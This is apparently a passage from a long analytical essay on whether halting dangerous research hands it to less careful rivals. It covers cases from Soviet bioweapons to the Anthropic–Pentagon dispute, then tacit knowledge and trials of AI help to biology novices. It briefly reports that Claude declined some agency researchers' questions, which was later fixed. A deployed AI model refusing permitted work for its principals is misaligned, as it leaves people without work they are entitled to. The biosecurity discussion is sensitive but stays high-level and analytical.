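| Turner's idea of making plutonium, 1940 | Less than two months against German physicists, about five years in public | Weizsäcker reached a similar idea, and the US government described plutonium production in 1945 |
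| The design of the atomic bomb, 1945 | About four years against the Soviet Union | Spies passed on the design and Soviet industry produced the plutonium |
| The idea of public-key cryptography, 1970 | Nearly seven years | Diffie and Hellman rediscovered and published it |
| Differential cryptanalysis, 1974 | About 16 years | Biham and Shamir rediscovered and published it |
| The full GPT-2 model, 2019 | About six months | Gokaslan and Cohen released a copy |
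| General access to Mythos Preview's ability to build attacks, 2026 | About five months | Z.ai released an open model with a similar ability |
| The weights of GLM-5.3, 2026 | A planned two weeks | Z.ai released them |

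## Who takes up abandoned work

Capable rivals are only the first part of the transfer claim. Whether abandoned work moves to them, and whether they are less careful, takes evidence from cases in which someone stopped. Four questions apply to each case:

1. Did others take up the work?
2. Were they less careful than the group that stopped?
3. Did the total amount of work fall?
4. Did the stopping cause others to take it up?

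Causation is the hardest to establish, because a rival may already have been doing the work. The best test is to compare the field with a similar one in which nobody stopped. Of the cases below, only stem cell research has been measured this way.

### Biological weapons after 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme. Britain, which had also given up its programme, then proposed a treaty banning such weapons. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, from CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, the Soviet Union at first opposed the proposal but changed its position in 1971. It signed the treaty in April 1972, but by then it had secretly decided to build a much larger weapons programme.

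*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the start of the Soviet programme to about 1928. By the late 1960s the programme was small and unproductive. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko had persuaded Soviet leaders to suppress genetics for decades, and many senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made biological ones unnecessary. Sometime between 1969 and 1971, the Soviet leadership decided to rebuild the programme around genetic engineering.

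Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, and General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme, did most to bring it about. Ovchinnikov wanted Soviet biology to catch up with the West. Several former weapons scientists said he had no personal interest in the weapons but knew the military would pay for the science. Smirnov wanted to save and enlarge his programme. Their proposal appealed to planners who feared war with the United States or China and routinely copied new Western technology.

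Zilinskas calls the resulting programme by far the world's largest and most sophisticated. Much of it belonged to Biopreparat, an organisation that pretended to be civilian. By 1987 Biopreparat could have produced 200 kilograms of dried anthrax or plague bacteria a week in wartime, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in *Issues in Science and Technology*. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed, but Russia now denies it.

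Many people in the Soviet programme believed the Americans had not stopped. The United States had destroyed its weapons in front of American and foreign reporters, but a Soviet delegation that visited a former weapons site in August 1972 found that the site's conversion to cancer research had hardly begun. The delegation's leader complained about the "superficiality" of the visit. Zilinskas and his colleague Milton Leitenberg interviewed former scientists, all of whom had attended KGB briefings where officials said American weapons research was continuing. Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officers knew this was false but may not have told the people making decisions.

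American intelligence had encouraged the mistake. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's book, describes a covert campaign in the late 1960s that falsely implied the United States had a secret programme. One channel was Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet general secretly working for the Americans. *Polyakov’s Run* (Garthoff, 2000) asked whether the deceivers had been "a little too clever". According to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), Leitenberg and Zilinskas concluded that, at a minimum, Soviet officials appear to have made more of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly believed the Americans were doing the same. They could not determine why the Soviet Union wanted the wider programme, and the archives remain closed.

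If this belief did drive the expansion, it counts against the transfer claim. The Soviet leaders would have been trying to match a rival they thought was still developing the weapons, and they might have felt less pressure if they had believed the rival had stopped. Zilinskas suggests that Nixon's decision may even have helped the Soviet officials who considered biological weapons useless. It could also have had the opposite effect, since a secret weapon is more useful against countries that do not expect it, but neither effect can be measured.

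The Soviet programme also used earlier American work. One of its small bombs closely resembled an American design in documents that the United States declassified in the 1970s. If the Americans had continued for another decade, Soviet engineers might have had more to copy.

The Soviet Union was plainly less scrupulous, since it broke a treaty it had helped write. Its carelessness also let anthrax escape from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979, killing more than 60 people, and officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat. But it had been working on biological weapons for four decades before Nixon's decision, and it would probably have had at least as much reason to expand that work if the United States had continued its own.

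### Stem cells after 2001

American limits on stem cell research allow a better test. Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body. Researchers study them in lines, which are populations of cells that keep dividing in the laboratory, and they destroy an embryo when they extract cells to start a new line. In August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the government would pay for such research for the first time, but only on lines that already existed. The Congressional Research Service's *Stem Cell Research* puts the number of eligible lines at 21. Researchers could still use private or state money to create and study new ones.

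In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) measured what happened next by counting later papers that cited any of 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells, taken from a government report of June 2001. They assumed that anyone continuing this research would cite at least one of the 16. For comparison, they used 51 important papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. That field also grew out of an American breakthrough in 1998, but the new policy did not affect it.

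Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in one field with the change in another. Suppose American scientists produce as many papers as foreign ones in both fields before the policy. Afterwards they produce 50 for every 100 foreign papers on stem cells, and 90 for every 100 on RNA interference. The drop in RNA interference shows that the American share was falling slightly anyway. The policy's estimated effect is therefore a 44% drop, since 0.50/0.90 is about 0.56. Furman and colleagues used a more complex model that also accounted for the age of each paper and the year of each citation.

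Furman and colleagues found that American stem cell research fell by about 51% in 2001 relative to research elsewhere, and by 59% in 2002 and 2003. The shortfall averaged 29% over the next four years, and by 2007 it was no longer statistically detectable. The policy was announced in August 2001, too late to explain much of that year's drop. They attribute the drop partly to uncertainty after the presidential election, when the new administration froze applications for funding.

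Much of the recovery came from American scientists who found other money or partners. The 25 leading universities recovered almost completely from an average shortfall of about 33%, while other American institutions had a shortfall of 46% and recovered only partly. Harvard, for example, opened a stem cell institute in 2004, raised about $50 million from donors by 2006, and kept the work physically separate from federally funded research. Papers written jointly by American and foreign scientists fell behind only in 2001. State governments had promised money too, but little of it had arrived when the recovery began.

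These figures compare the United States with other countries, so they do not directly show whether total research fell. The statistical model also includes an estimate for stem cell research outside the United States, which Furman and colleagues describe as worldwide output, and it shows no significant rise compared with RNA interference. If foreign laboratories grew only as expected while American ones fell behind, total research was lower than expected for a few years. But 16 papers are a small base, and the estimate could have missed a moderate increase abroad.

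The Scientist's *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune* argues that the limits increased research worldwide by prompting states, companies and donors to pay for it. That may be true over a longer period, since California voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research in 2004. The citations end in 2007, too early to show most of the research that money funded.

It is also unclear whether the people who took up the work were less careful. British scientists needed a licence from a national regulator, a stricter requirement than many privately funded American laboratories faced. In South Korea, Hwang Woo-suk used eggs from junior members of his own team and fabricated results that *Science* published in 2004 and 2005. There is no evidence that American policy led him to do either. For people who thought it wrong to destroy embryos at all, how carefully a laboratory worked made no difference.

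### Influenza and coronavirus research

In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals. It asked researchers who already had grants to pause voluntarily. The pause affected about 20 projects, and the National Institutes of Health later exempted roughly half of them, mostly because of their value to public health. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a special review for such work.

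At least some of the best-known research was put on hold instead of moving elsewhere. The pause stopped projects run by Yoshihiro Kawaoka and Ron Fouchier, whose bird flu papers had caused the earlier dispute over publication. In early 2019 *Science* reported that the government had approved both men's plans to resume. Fouchier worked in the Netherlands, so the pause also affected a foreign laboratory that depended on American money.

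Critics of the NIH later claimed that the pause had pushed coronavirus research to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, or that officials had sent it there to evade the rules. Part of this story is documented. The NIH awarded a grant for research on bat coronaviruses to EcoHealth Alliance, an organisation in New York, which passed about $600,000 to the Wuhan institute over five years. In 2016 NIH officials decided that the pause did not cover the project, on condition that EcoHealth stop and report if an altered virus grew much better than expected. In 2021 the NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to report promptly an experiment in which mice infected with an altered virus became sicker. In 2023 the US government barred the Wuhan institute from federal funding for ten years.

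The claim that the pause caused the work to move is an inference, and the dates do not support it well. The NIH awarded the grant in spring 2014, several months before the pause. The Wuhan scientists had by then studied bat coronaviruses for about a decade, largely with Chinese money. The grant does show that American money supported work abroad while similar work at home was restricted. To show a transfer, someone would need to identify a project that an American laboratory gave up and the Wuhan institute then took over.

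The evidence of a difference in care is better. The institute's leading coronavirus researcher, Shi Zhengli, told *Science* in 2020 that her team had done some of its work at biosafety level 2, which requires fewer precautions than the level 3 laboratories that many American scientists used for comparable viruses. This matters whether or not the Covid-19 pandemic began in a laboratory, which remains unresolved. But the institute also did some of its work at level 2 before the pause.

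On 5 May 2025 President Donald Trump issued an executive order ending federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight. The order also suspended such funding in the United States until officials wrote a new policy, which they had 120 days to do. That July the NIH suspended dozens of studies, including some on tuberculosis, and scientists complained that much of this research was not especially dangerous. The deadline passed in September 2025, but the government did not issue its lasting policy until 20 July 2026.

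Ending American grants to a foreign laboratory stops the United States from paying for a transfer, but the laboratory can still find another sponsor. It is too early to know how often this has happened. Three to five years of publications would be much better evidence than individual grants, if they were compared with publications in a similar field, as in the stem cell study.

### The gene-edited babies

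In December 2015 scientists from many countries met in Washington to discuss changing the genes of human embryos. The organisers said in their closing statement that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed that the use was appropriate. Like the moratorium before Asilomar, the statement had no legal force, but that moratorium lasted for months, whereas the statement set no end date.

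In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. He was far less careful than the scientists who had held back from such work. He said he had wanted to protect the girls from HIV, but doctors already had safer ways to prevent a father with HIV from infecting his child, and the edits did not exactly reproduce the natural mutation that gives some people resistance. A Chinese court later found that He and his collaborators had forged ethical review documents.

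It is much less clear that their restraint caused his work. The editing method had been public since 2012, and his training and equipment were not unusual. Restraint may have made the project more attractive, because he could still become famous as the first to do it. But he could have wanted that fame without any international statement, and might have hurried more if others had been openly competing for it. He also pointed to a 2017 report by the US National Academies, which said that clinical trials might become acceptable under strict conditions. Such a statement can encourage someone who believes he already meets the conditions.

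Chinese authorities stopped He Jiankui's research, and in December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison. By then a third gene-edited child had been born. China tightened its laws, and in 2019 a group of prominent scientists called for a global moratorium. That year Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, said he wanted to edit embryos for use in pregnancies. The Russian health ministry called this premature, and he has announced no births.

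Only three edited children are publicly known. There would probably have been more if clinics had been free to offer the procedure since 2015, so restraint appears to have reduced the total even though one man ignored it. Detection was the weak point, because several American scientists had known of He's plans, and at least one had heard about the pregnancy, but none raised a public alarm. Pressure to edit embryos is also returning. In May 2025 three gene-therapy organisations called for a ten-year moratorium, while American start-ups were raising money to study embryo editing.

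### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon began Project Maven, which used AI to pick out people and objects in drone video. Google supplied some of the software. When employees learned of the contract in 2018, several thousand signed a letter saying the company should not be "in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. Google announced in June that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following March. It also promised not to develop AI for weapons.

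Palantir, which makes data-analysis software for governments, took over much of the work, and Anduril, a new weapons company, joined the project. By 2025 the Pentagon had raised the limit on Palantir's Maven contract to about $1.3 billion, whereas Google's original contract was reportedly worth at least $9 million.

This case best fits the first half of Wiener's claim. The Pentagon had a budget and a clear need and was looking for suppliers, much as George's weapons laboratory had a post to fill. In the break-even calculation, the chance that someone else would step in was close to one. The later growth is harder to attribute to Google's withdrawal, because the military was already expanding its use of AI and other contractors had worked on Maven from the start.

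Nobody outside the project can say whether the replacements were less careful, because there are no public figures on how often each company's software misidentified people or how often military staff acted on the mistakes. Palantir's leaders were much keener on military work than Google's employees, but that does not mean they were less careful. A company whose main business is defence may have more experience of testing software for combat and more to lose from a fatal error. The Pentagon's rules on the use of force applied whichever company supplied the software.

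Google's restraint on military AI also proved temporary. In February 2025, less than seven years after its refusal, it dropped its promise not to work on weapons. According to Harris and Cho, the Pentagon had admitted Google and other companies to its classified systems by 1 May 2026.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon differs from Google's because Anthropic wanted to keep working with the military. Anthropic says it was the first company to put a frontier model on classified government networks, in June 2024. In July 2025, it and three other AI companies received Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains that the Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted to exclude fully autonomous weapons, because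 it said current models were too unreliable for them, and mass surveillance of Americans, which it said would violate fundamental rights.

On 27 February 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a "supply-chain risk". By 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from eight technology companies in its classified systems, including xAI and Google but not Anthropic. OpenAI had also made an agreement with the Pentagon.

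The replacements were not obviously less scrupulous. OpenAI says its defence contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions", in principles published on 8 July and quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On paper, these limits cover both of Anthropic's exceptions and add a third. If OpenAI enforces them, the Pentagon replaced one supplier with another that has very similar rules.

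The wording is ambiguous, however. A contract may forbid "mass domestic surveillance" but let the government decide what counts, or may forbid only what the law already prohibits. Anthropic wanted limits that would hold even where the law allowed a use. The full contracts would show how different the companies' positions are, but outsiders have mainly the companies' own descriptions. OpenAI also writes that companies should help inform decisions about military use, "not make them alone", which suggests it may defer to the government more readily than Anthropic.

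Less is known about the limits the other suppliers accepted. xAI's record is a reason for concern, since its chatbot Grok praised Hitler in public posts in July 2025, days before the company announced its own Pentagon contract. However, a fault in a public chatbot is weak evidence of what a company allows on a classified system. The eight suppliers accepted terms that Anthropic refused, but that alone does not show that all of them are less careful.

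Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In August a federal judge in California permanently blocked the designation under one of those laws, along with Hegseth's order that defence contractors stop doing business with the company. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the judge found the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy.

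On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, explains why the results differed. The law in the California case applied only to a supplier with a bad motive, and nobody had shown that Anthropic had one. The majority in Washington decided that the other law had no such requirement, but the dissenting judge thought it did.

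The D.C. Circuit majority agreed that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and cost lives. Claude had declined to answer some researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would break its terms of use. Anthropic had since fixed the refusals, and the government had dropped its claim that the company could tamper with a model already in military use. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* notes that the majority attributed the designation to Anthropic's rejection of a contract term, not its public advocacy. Anthropic had challenged the ruling by 13 November, but the Pentagon could keep the company's products out of military systems in the meantime.

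The ruling could make Wiener's claim truer in future. If a supplier risks exclusion by insisting on limits, companies that want military work have a reason to ask for fewer, and the government would be selecting suppliers partly for their willingness to accept its terms. Customers can push companies in the other direction. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store the day after Trump's order, and OpenAI reportedly lost users over its own agreement. This resembles the spirals Glover described, in which a refusal changes what other people consider respectable. Neither effect shows whether anyone has used AI for the purposes Anthropic wanted to exclude.

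### The cases compared

The table lists a group as less careful only if there is evidence about its conduct beyond the fact that it accepted work someone else refused.

| Who stopped or held back | Did others take up the work? | Were they less careful? | Did the total fall? | Did the stopping cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US biological weapons programme, 1969 | The Soviet Union expanded an existing programme | Yes | Probably not | Unlikely, though Soviet motives are partly unknown |
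| The US government, funding for new stem cell lines, 2001 | Yes, including many American scientists with other funding | Mixed | Probably, for a few years | Partly |
| The US government, funding for some virus research, 2014–2017 | No documented transfer, and some projects waited | Some Wuhan work used fewer precautions, but it was already under way | In the United States, yes; worldwide, unknown | Unproven |
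| The US government, funding for gain-of-function research, since 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Most scientists, gene-edited babies, 2015 | One known group | Yes | Probably | No good evidence |
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | Yes | Unknown | No | Yes for Google's share, but probably not for the later growth |
| Anthropic, two military uses, 2026 | Other companies took over the wider role; whether anyone took up the two uses is unknown | Unknown, though OpenAI lists similar limits | Unknown | Partly, since the government excluded Anthropic |

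These cases are all well known, and they make transfer look more common than it is because people tend to forget projects that stayed abandoned, like those Maas collects. Suppose scientists abandon 100 dangerous projects and other people take up 20 of them. If half of those 20 become famous, but only 5% of the other 80 do, a historian will know of ten projects that were taken up and four that were not. Transfer will seem to happen 71% of the time instead of 20%.

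The sample is also unusual because most of the cases involve a wealthy government or company with a strong interest in the result, which makes a replacement easier to find. A laboratory that drops an obscure project with no buyer is harder to replace, and there may be many more laboratories like that.

Secrecy biases the sample in the opposite direction, because a successor who hides the work does not appear in it. The Soviet Union concealed its expanded biological weapons programme for about two decades. A historian compiling this table in 1975 might well have listed the American renunciation as a success, believing that the Soviet Union had also given up the weapons.

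## How much a publication gives an attacker

Much research takes tacit knowledge, which readers have to gain by practice, so having the text of a dangerous paper is often not enough to do what it describes. People who want to suppress such papers and people who think suppression is futile often assume that it is enough. If they were right, one publication could arm every reader, and a secret would be worthless as soon as it leaked. Where the necessary skill is scarce, a publication gives an attacker less than the suppressors fear. Other people also need longer to pick up abandoned work, which counts against the claim that suppression hands research to the least scrupulous.

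### The skill behind the bomb

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, of the University of Edinburgh, examined this assumption for nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They contrasted explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols, copy and send, with tacit knowledge, which people pass on by demonstration and practice. Most adults can ride a bicycle, but none could write instructions that would let a child ride off at the first attempt. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* applies the same distinction to where would-be nuclear states find their workers.

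Their evidence begins with the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, which reprints the study, the idea of an atomic bomb was essentially complete by April 1943, when the physicist Robert Serber lectured on it to the first recruits. Eugene Wigner had advised Edward Teller not to join, because he thought turning the idea into a weapon would be too easy. The laboratory needed more than two years and several thousand staff to do it, and many of them worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

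MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of the weapons laboratories. The designers used computer programs of up to a million lines but insisted that these did not replace human judgement. By 1995 the United States had only a few dozen fully experienced designers.

The last evidence is how long other countries took to copy the bomb. In the newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi point out that Soviet designers took slightly longer to copy the American bomb than the Americans had taken to make it, even with the description from Klaus Fuchs. Britain also took longer, although several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb. Iraq bought much of the equipment it needed but had not solved all the design problems by 1991, partly because it lacked skilled people.

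These times are weaker evidence than they seem, because both the Soviet Union and Britain had to produce plutonium as well as design a bomb. Weapons designers also have an interest in believing that nobody can replace them. The young physicists at Livermore who worked from public sources may not be a counterexample, because they only had to design a weapon on paper, and much of the tacit knowledge that MacKenzie and Spinardi describe comes from making and testing the parts.

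MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded from this evidence that nuclear weapons could be uninvented, in "an important (though qualified) sense", if every country stopped designing and making them for long enough, perhaps two generations. The people with the skills would die without passing them on. The documents would survive, but anyone who wanted a bomb would have to reinvent much of it.

They made three qualifications. People would still know that a bomb is possible, which would encourage them to keep trying, as Wiener argued. They could learn some of the skills from civilian nuclear power and conventional weapons. And a group that wanted only a crude device might need much less skill than a national programme. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, once argued that such a group could succeed with readily available equipment if it obtained the nuclear material. He later put his name to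 a more cautious assessment that the group would need people with practical experience in several fields.

If MacKenzie and Spinardi are right, a halt can become more effective the longer it lasts. Skill decays when nobody uses it, so a country that breaks a halt after fifty years has more to relearn than one that breaks it after five, which gives inspectors more time to notice. In the simple model of rediscovery, by contrast, the chance that someone has found a withheld result only rises with time.

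But when a laboratory closes, a rival can hire its staff and gain skills it could never have learned from the laboratory's papers. Anyone who ends a dangerous project therefore has a reason to find the staff other work.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, provides the best-documented test of what an ill-intentioned group can do with published science. In the 1990s it ran the most extensive biological weapons programme yet discovered outside a government. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues studied the programme in *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012) with the help of senior members, some of them on death row. Bleek, who worked on that research in its early stages, summarises its findings in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

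The cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and virology at university, and another senior member was a doctor. Between 1990 and 1993 the cult tried to make two biological weapons and sprayed large quantities of what it produced around Tokyo. There is no evidence that anyone became ill, including members who accidentally exposed themselves.

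Bleek thinks the cult most likely never obtained a harmful strain of either organism. Even with one, it would probably have failed at a later stage, since its leading biologist had little practical experience with bacteria and its methods of spreading the material were crude.

Its chemical programme was much more successful. The cult made the nerve agent sarin and killed people with it on several occasions, including more than a dozen on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) recounts how Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led the research, explained the difference at the launch of his report. He said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe. A published method may therefore be much more useful to an attacker in chemistry than in biology.

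The cult was also careless, which makes its failure less reassuring. It sprayed one product that had not harmed mice. It kept trying for years, and the police did little to stop it. After neighbours complained of a foul smell in 1993, officers took samples from around one of its buildings but did not have them tested until after the subway attack. A group with as much money and an experienced microbiologist might have gone much further.

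The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, concluded that the Americans had exaggerated the danger of biological weapons to lure groups like his away from more effective ones. Bleek doubts that anyone planned this. But the case adds a point to Bostrom's warning about attention hazards, because public alarm can also lead attackers towards a method they can't use.

The fewer other obstacles Aum faced, the more one publication would have helped it. Suppose an attack takes five steps and a group has a 50% chance of completing each. Its chance of completing all five is about 3% (0.5⁵), and a paper that makes one step certain raises this only to about 6%. A more skilled group with a 90% chance at each of four steps but a 5% chance at the fifth also starts at about 3%, but a paper that makes the fifth step certain raises its chance to about 66%.

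### Beginners with an AI model

An AI model might help with many steps instead of one, because a beginner can ask it what went wrong and try again. In a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, one of the researchers who investigated this pointed out that OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. That result did not show whether a beginner with the model could do the physical work.

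Hong, Kleinman and colleagues reported the largest public experiment on the question in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and their filters for dangerous biological questions were switched off.

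Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked through five tasks that represented the stages of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. They received safety training but no teaching in laboratory methods. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The difference means very little, because two more successes in the AI group would have reversed it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

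The researchers therefore combined the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have reduced the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it. The AI group also got further through most of the procedures, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

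The participants' experience suggests why the benefit was modest. People in the AI group became less convinced over time that the models were helping. The models often gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks, and beginners could not easily spot the errors. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. Such videos may give the public some of the skill that written methods leave out.

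One result suggests that people can overestimate how much a lack of tacit knowledge hinders beginners. The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult without a teacher, yet 55% of the internet group and 69% of the AI group managed it. Across both groups, nine beginners completed the core sequence in eight weeks.

Participants had an easier task than an attacker would, because the trial supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, and let them complete the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. But each participant had at most 156 hours in the laboratory, while a determined group could practise for years. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* notes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effect of AI in the real world.

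Experts had expected a bigger effect. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 47 specialists in biosecurity and virology and 30 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. According to Hong and colleagues, those surveyed predicted that 27% of participants with AI and 12% of those without it would complete the core sequence. Both figures were far too high, so the forecasters had underestimated how hard the work was and overestimated the AI.

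AI helped beginners much more on tasks they could do at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people on difficult questions and programming problems related to biosecurity. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it (interval 2.6 to 6.9). On three of the four tests that experts had also taken, beginners with AI scored higher than experts who had only the internet. However, the experts had at most 30 minutes for each question, while the beginners had ample time. The AI models often did better alone than when beginners used them.

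The two studies used overlapping sets of AI models but produced very different results. Differences in participants and tests may explain part of the gap, but one would expect such a gap if AI supplies explicit knowledge readily and manual skill poorly. A test consisting only of questions can therefore exaggerate how much a model would help someone in a laboratory.

Both studies used models from the first half or middle of 2025, so their results don't set an upper limit on what later models can do. Better models may make fewer mistakes, and people may get better at using them. GovAI's note calls for a new trial about every six months to check whether improving test scores mean more help in practice.

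Studies of beginners may also miss the people who matter most. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that help to experts is more important and will come sooner. An experienced biologist can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question, and already has the manual skill. In the five-step example, experts are the ones with one obstacle left. The GovAI note recommends piloting trials with experts but says they would probably be substantially harder to design, and Hong and colleagues' result can't be used to predict what such trials would find.

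### When publication helps defenders more

A publication that helps an attacker may still leave them worse off overall if it helps defenders more. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out what determines which side gains more.

To judge how much a publication helps attackers, Shevlane and Dafoe first ask whether attackers would have found or obtained the knowledge anyway. They then ask whether attackers will read the publication, understand it and have everything else they need to use it. The attackers who gain most are skilled enough to apply the result but not to discover it, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone".

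Defenders, too, may already know what a publication reveals, or be unable to use it. Publication helps them most if it brings more people to work on the problem, an effective solution is possible, and the solution can reach everyone who needs it at a reasonable cost. It helps less if knowing about the attack doesn't help with defence. The design of a machine for enriching uranium, for example, does not help anyone build a better bomb shelter.

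The answers differ greatly between two typical cases:

| Question | A fault in widely used software | A pathogen with no good treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers find it anyway? | Often | Rarely, outside advanced laboratories |
| Can they use what they read? | Easily, if it includes working code | Only with skill, materials and equipment |
| Does an effective defence exist? | Usually, within weeks | Perhaps not for years |
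| How does the defence reach people? | Often by automatic update | Through trials, manufacture and distribution |

Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that publishing software faults often helps defenders, at least once the maker has had time to prepare a fix. As an example of a pathogen that is hard to defend against, they gave HIV, which still has no vaccine. The case for publication is much stronger if scientists can develop a treatment fairly quickly. Flaws in physical locks can also be hard to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks.

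They warned AI researchers against borrowing their rules from computer security, which many had done during the argument over GPT-2. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the graduates who copied the model, criticised OpenAI's delay of several months by comparing it with the month or so that security researchers often wait before disclosing a flaw. A month is reasonable in security because many programs can be repaired in that time, but there was no similar repair for convincing fake text.

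People who misuse AI often exploit ordinary social habits, which are slow to change. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is too useful to give up. Software that detects fakes can help, but attackers can test their fakes against it and use only those it misses. Checking every telephone call would also be expensive and intrusive.

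Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively expected that publishing AI research would harm security more than it helped in a significant fraction of cases. They considered only deliberate misuse, not the wider benefits of openness, such as scientific progress and outside scrutiny, so a paper could harm security on balance and still be worth publishing.

The most controversial part of Shevlane and Dafoe's analysis is how it treats replaceability. Researchers often say that withholding a result is pointless because another group will soon publish it. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore that argument when deciding whether to publish, and ask what choice they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise ten laboratories could all publish the same dangerous result because each expected the others to.

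Glover's objection to asking "what if everyone did the same?" applies to a researcher who publishes only when a rival is certain to do so anyway. But researchers are seldom certain, and publication may become inevitable because they believe it is. The question suits a journal or funder, whose decision sets a rule for many people. It is less persuasive for a researcher whose rival's paper is already in print, for whom the better guide is how much risk a second paper would add.

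### One rule in two fields

Suppose anyone who finds a danger must privately tell the likely defenders, then publish everything 90 days later. If the danger is a flaw in a phone app, the maker might write a fix and update nearly every phone within 40 days. If attackers need 10 days after publication to build an attack, they are ready on day 100, at least 60 days after those phones were updated. Publication also lets other programmers learn from the mistake.

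Now suppose the finding is a way to make a pathogen more dangerous, and a countermeasure would take eight years. A capable group needs two years of laboratory work after reading the paper and is ready after about two and a quarter years, which leaves people unprotected for five and three quarters. Even if publication helped defenders finish a year earlier, the gap would be almost five years.

The need for tacit knowledge can close that gap. If the group needed ten years of trial and error after reading the paper, the countermeasure would arrive first. Whether to publish therefore depends on how long the work takes once the text is available, which trials like Hong and colleagues' help to estimate. The answer could change even if the paper doesn't, since a better AI assistant or an experienced recruit might cut ten years to two.

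The opposite rule, permanent secrecy, works badly in the software case, for the reasons that led security researchers to set disclosure deadlines. In the pathogen case, secrecy gives defenders time to develop a countermeasure, as long as they can still learn what they need.

### Faults that stay unrepaired

Software has its advantage only when repairs reach the people at risk. Suppose the same fault is in hospital scanners, and technicians need three years to replace the software by hand. Attackers who are ready on day 100 then have more than two and a half years to exploit the fault. For those hospitals, the fault is more like the pathogen than the fault in a phone app. The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026 are similar, since replacing the affected systems will take years.

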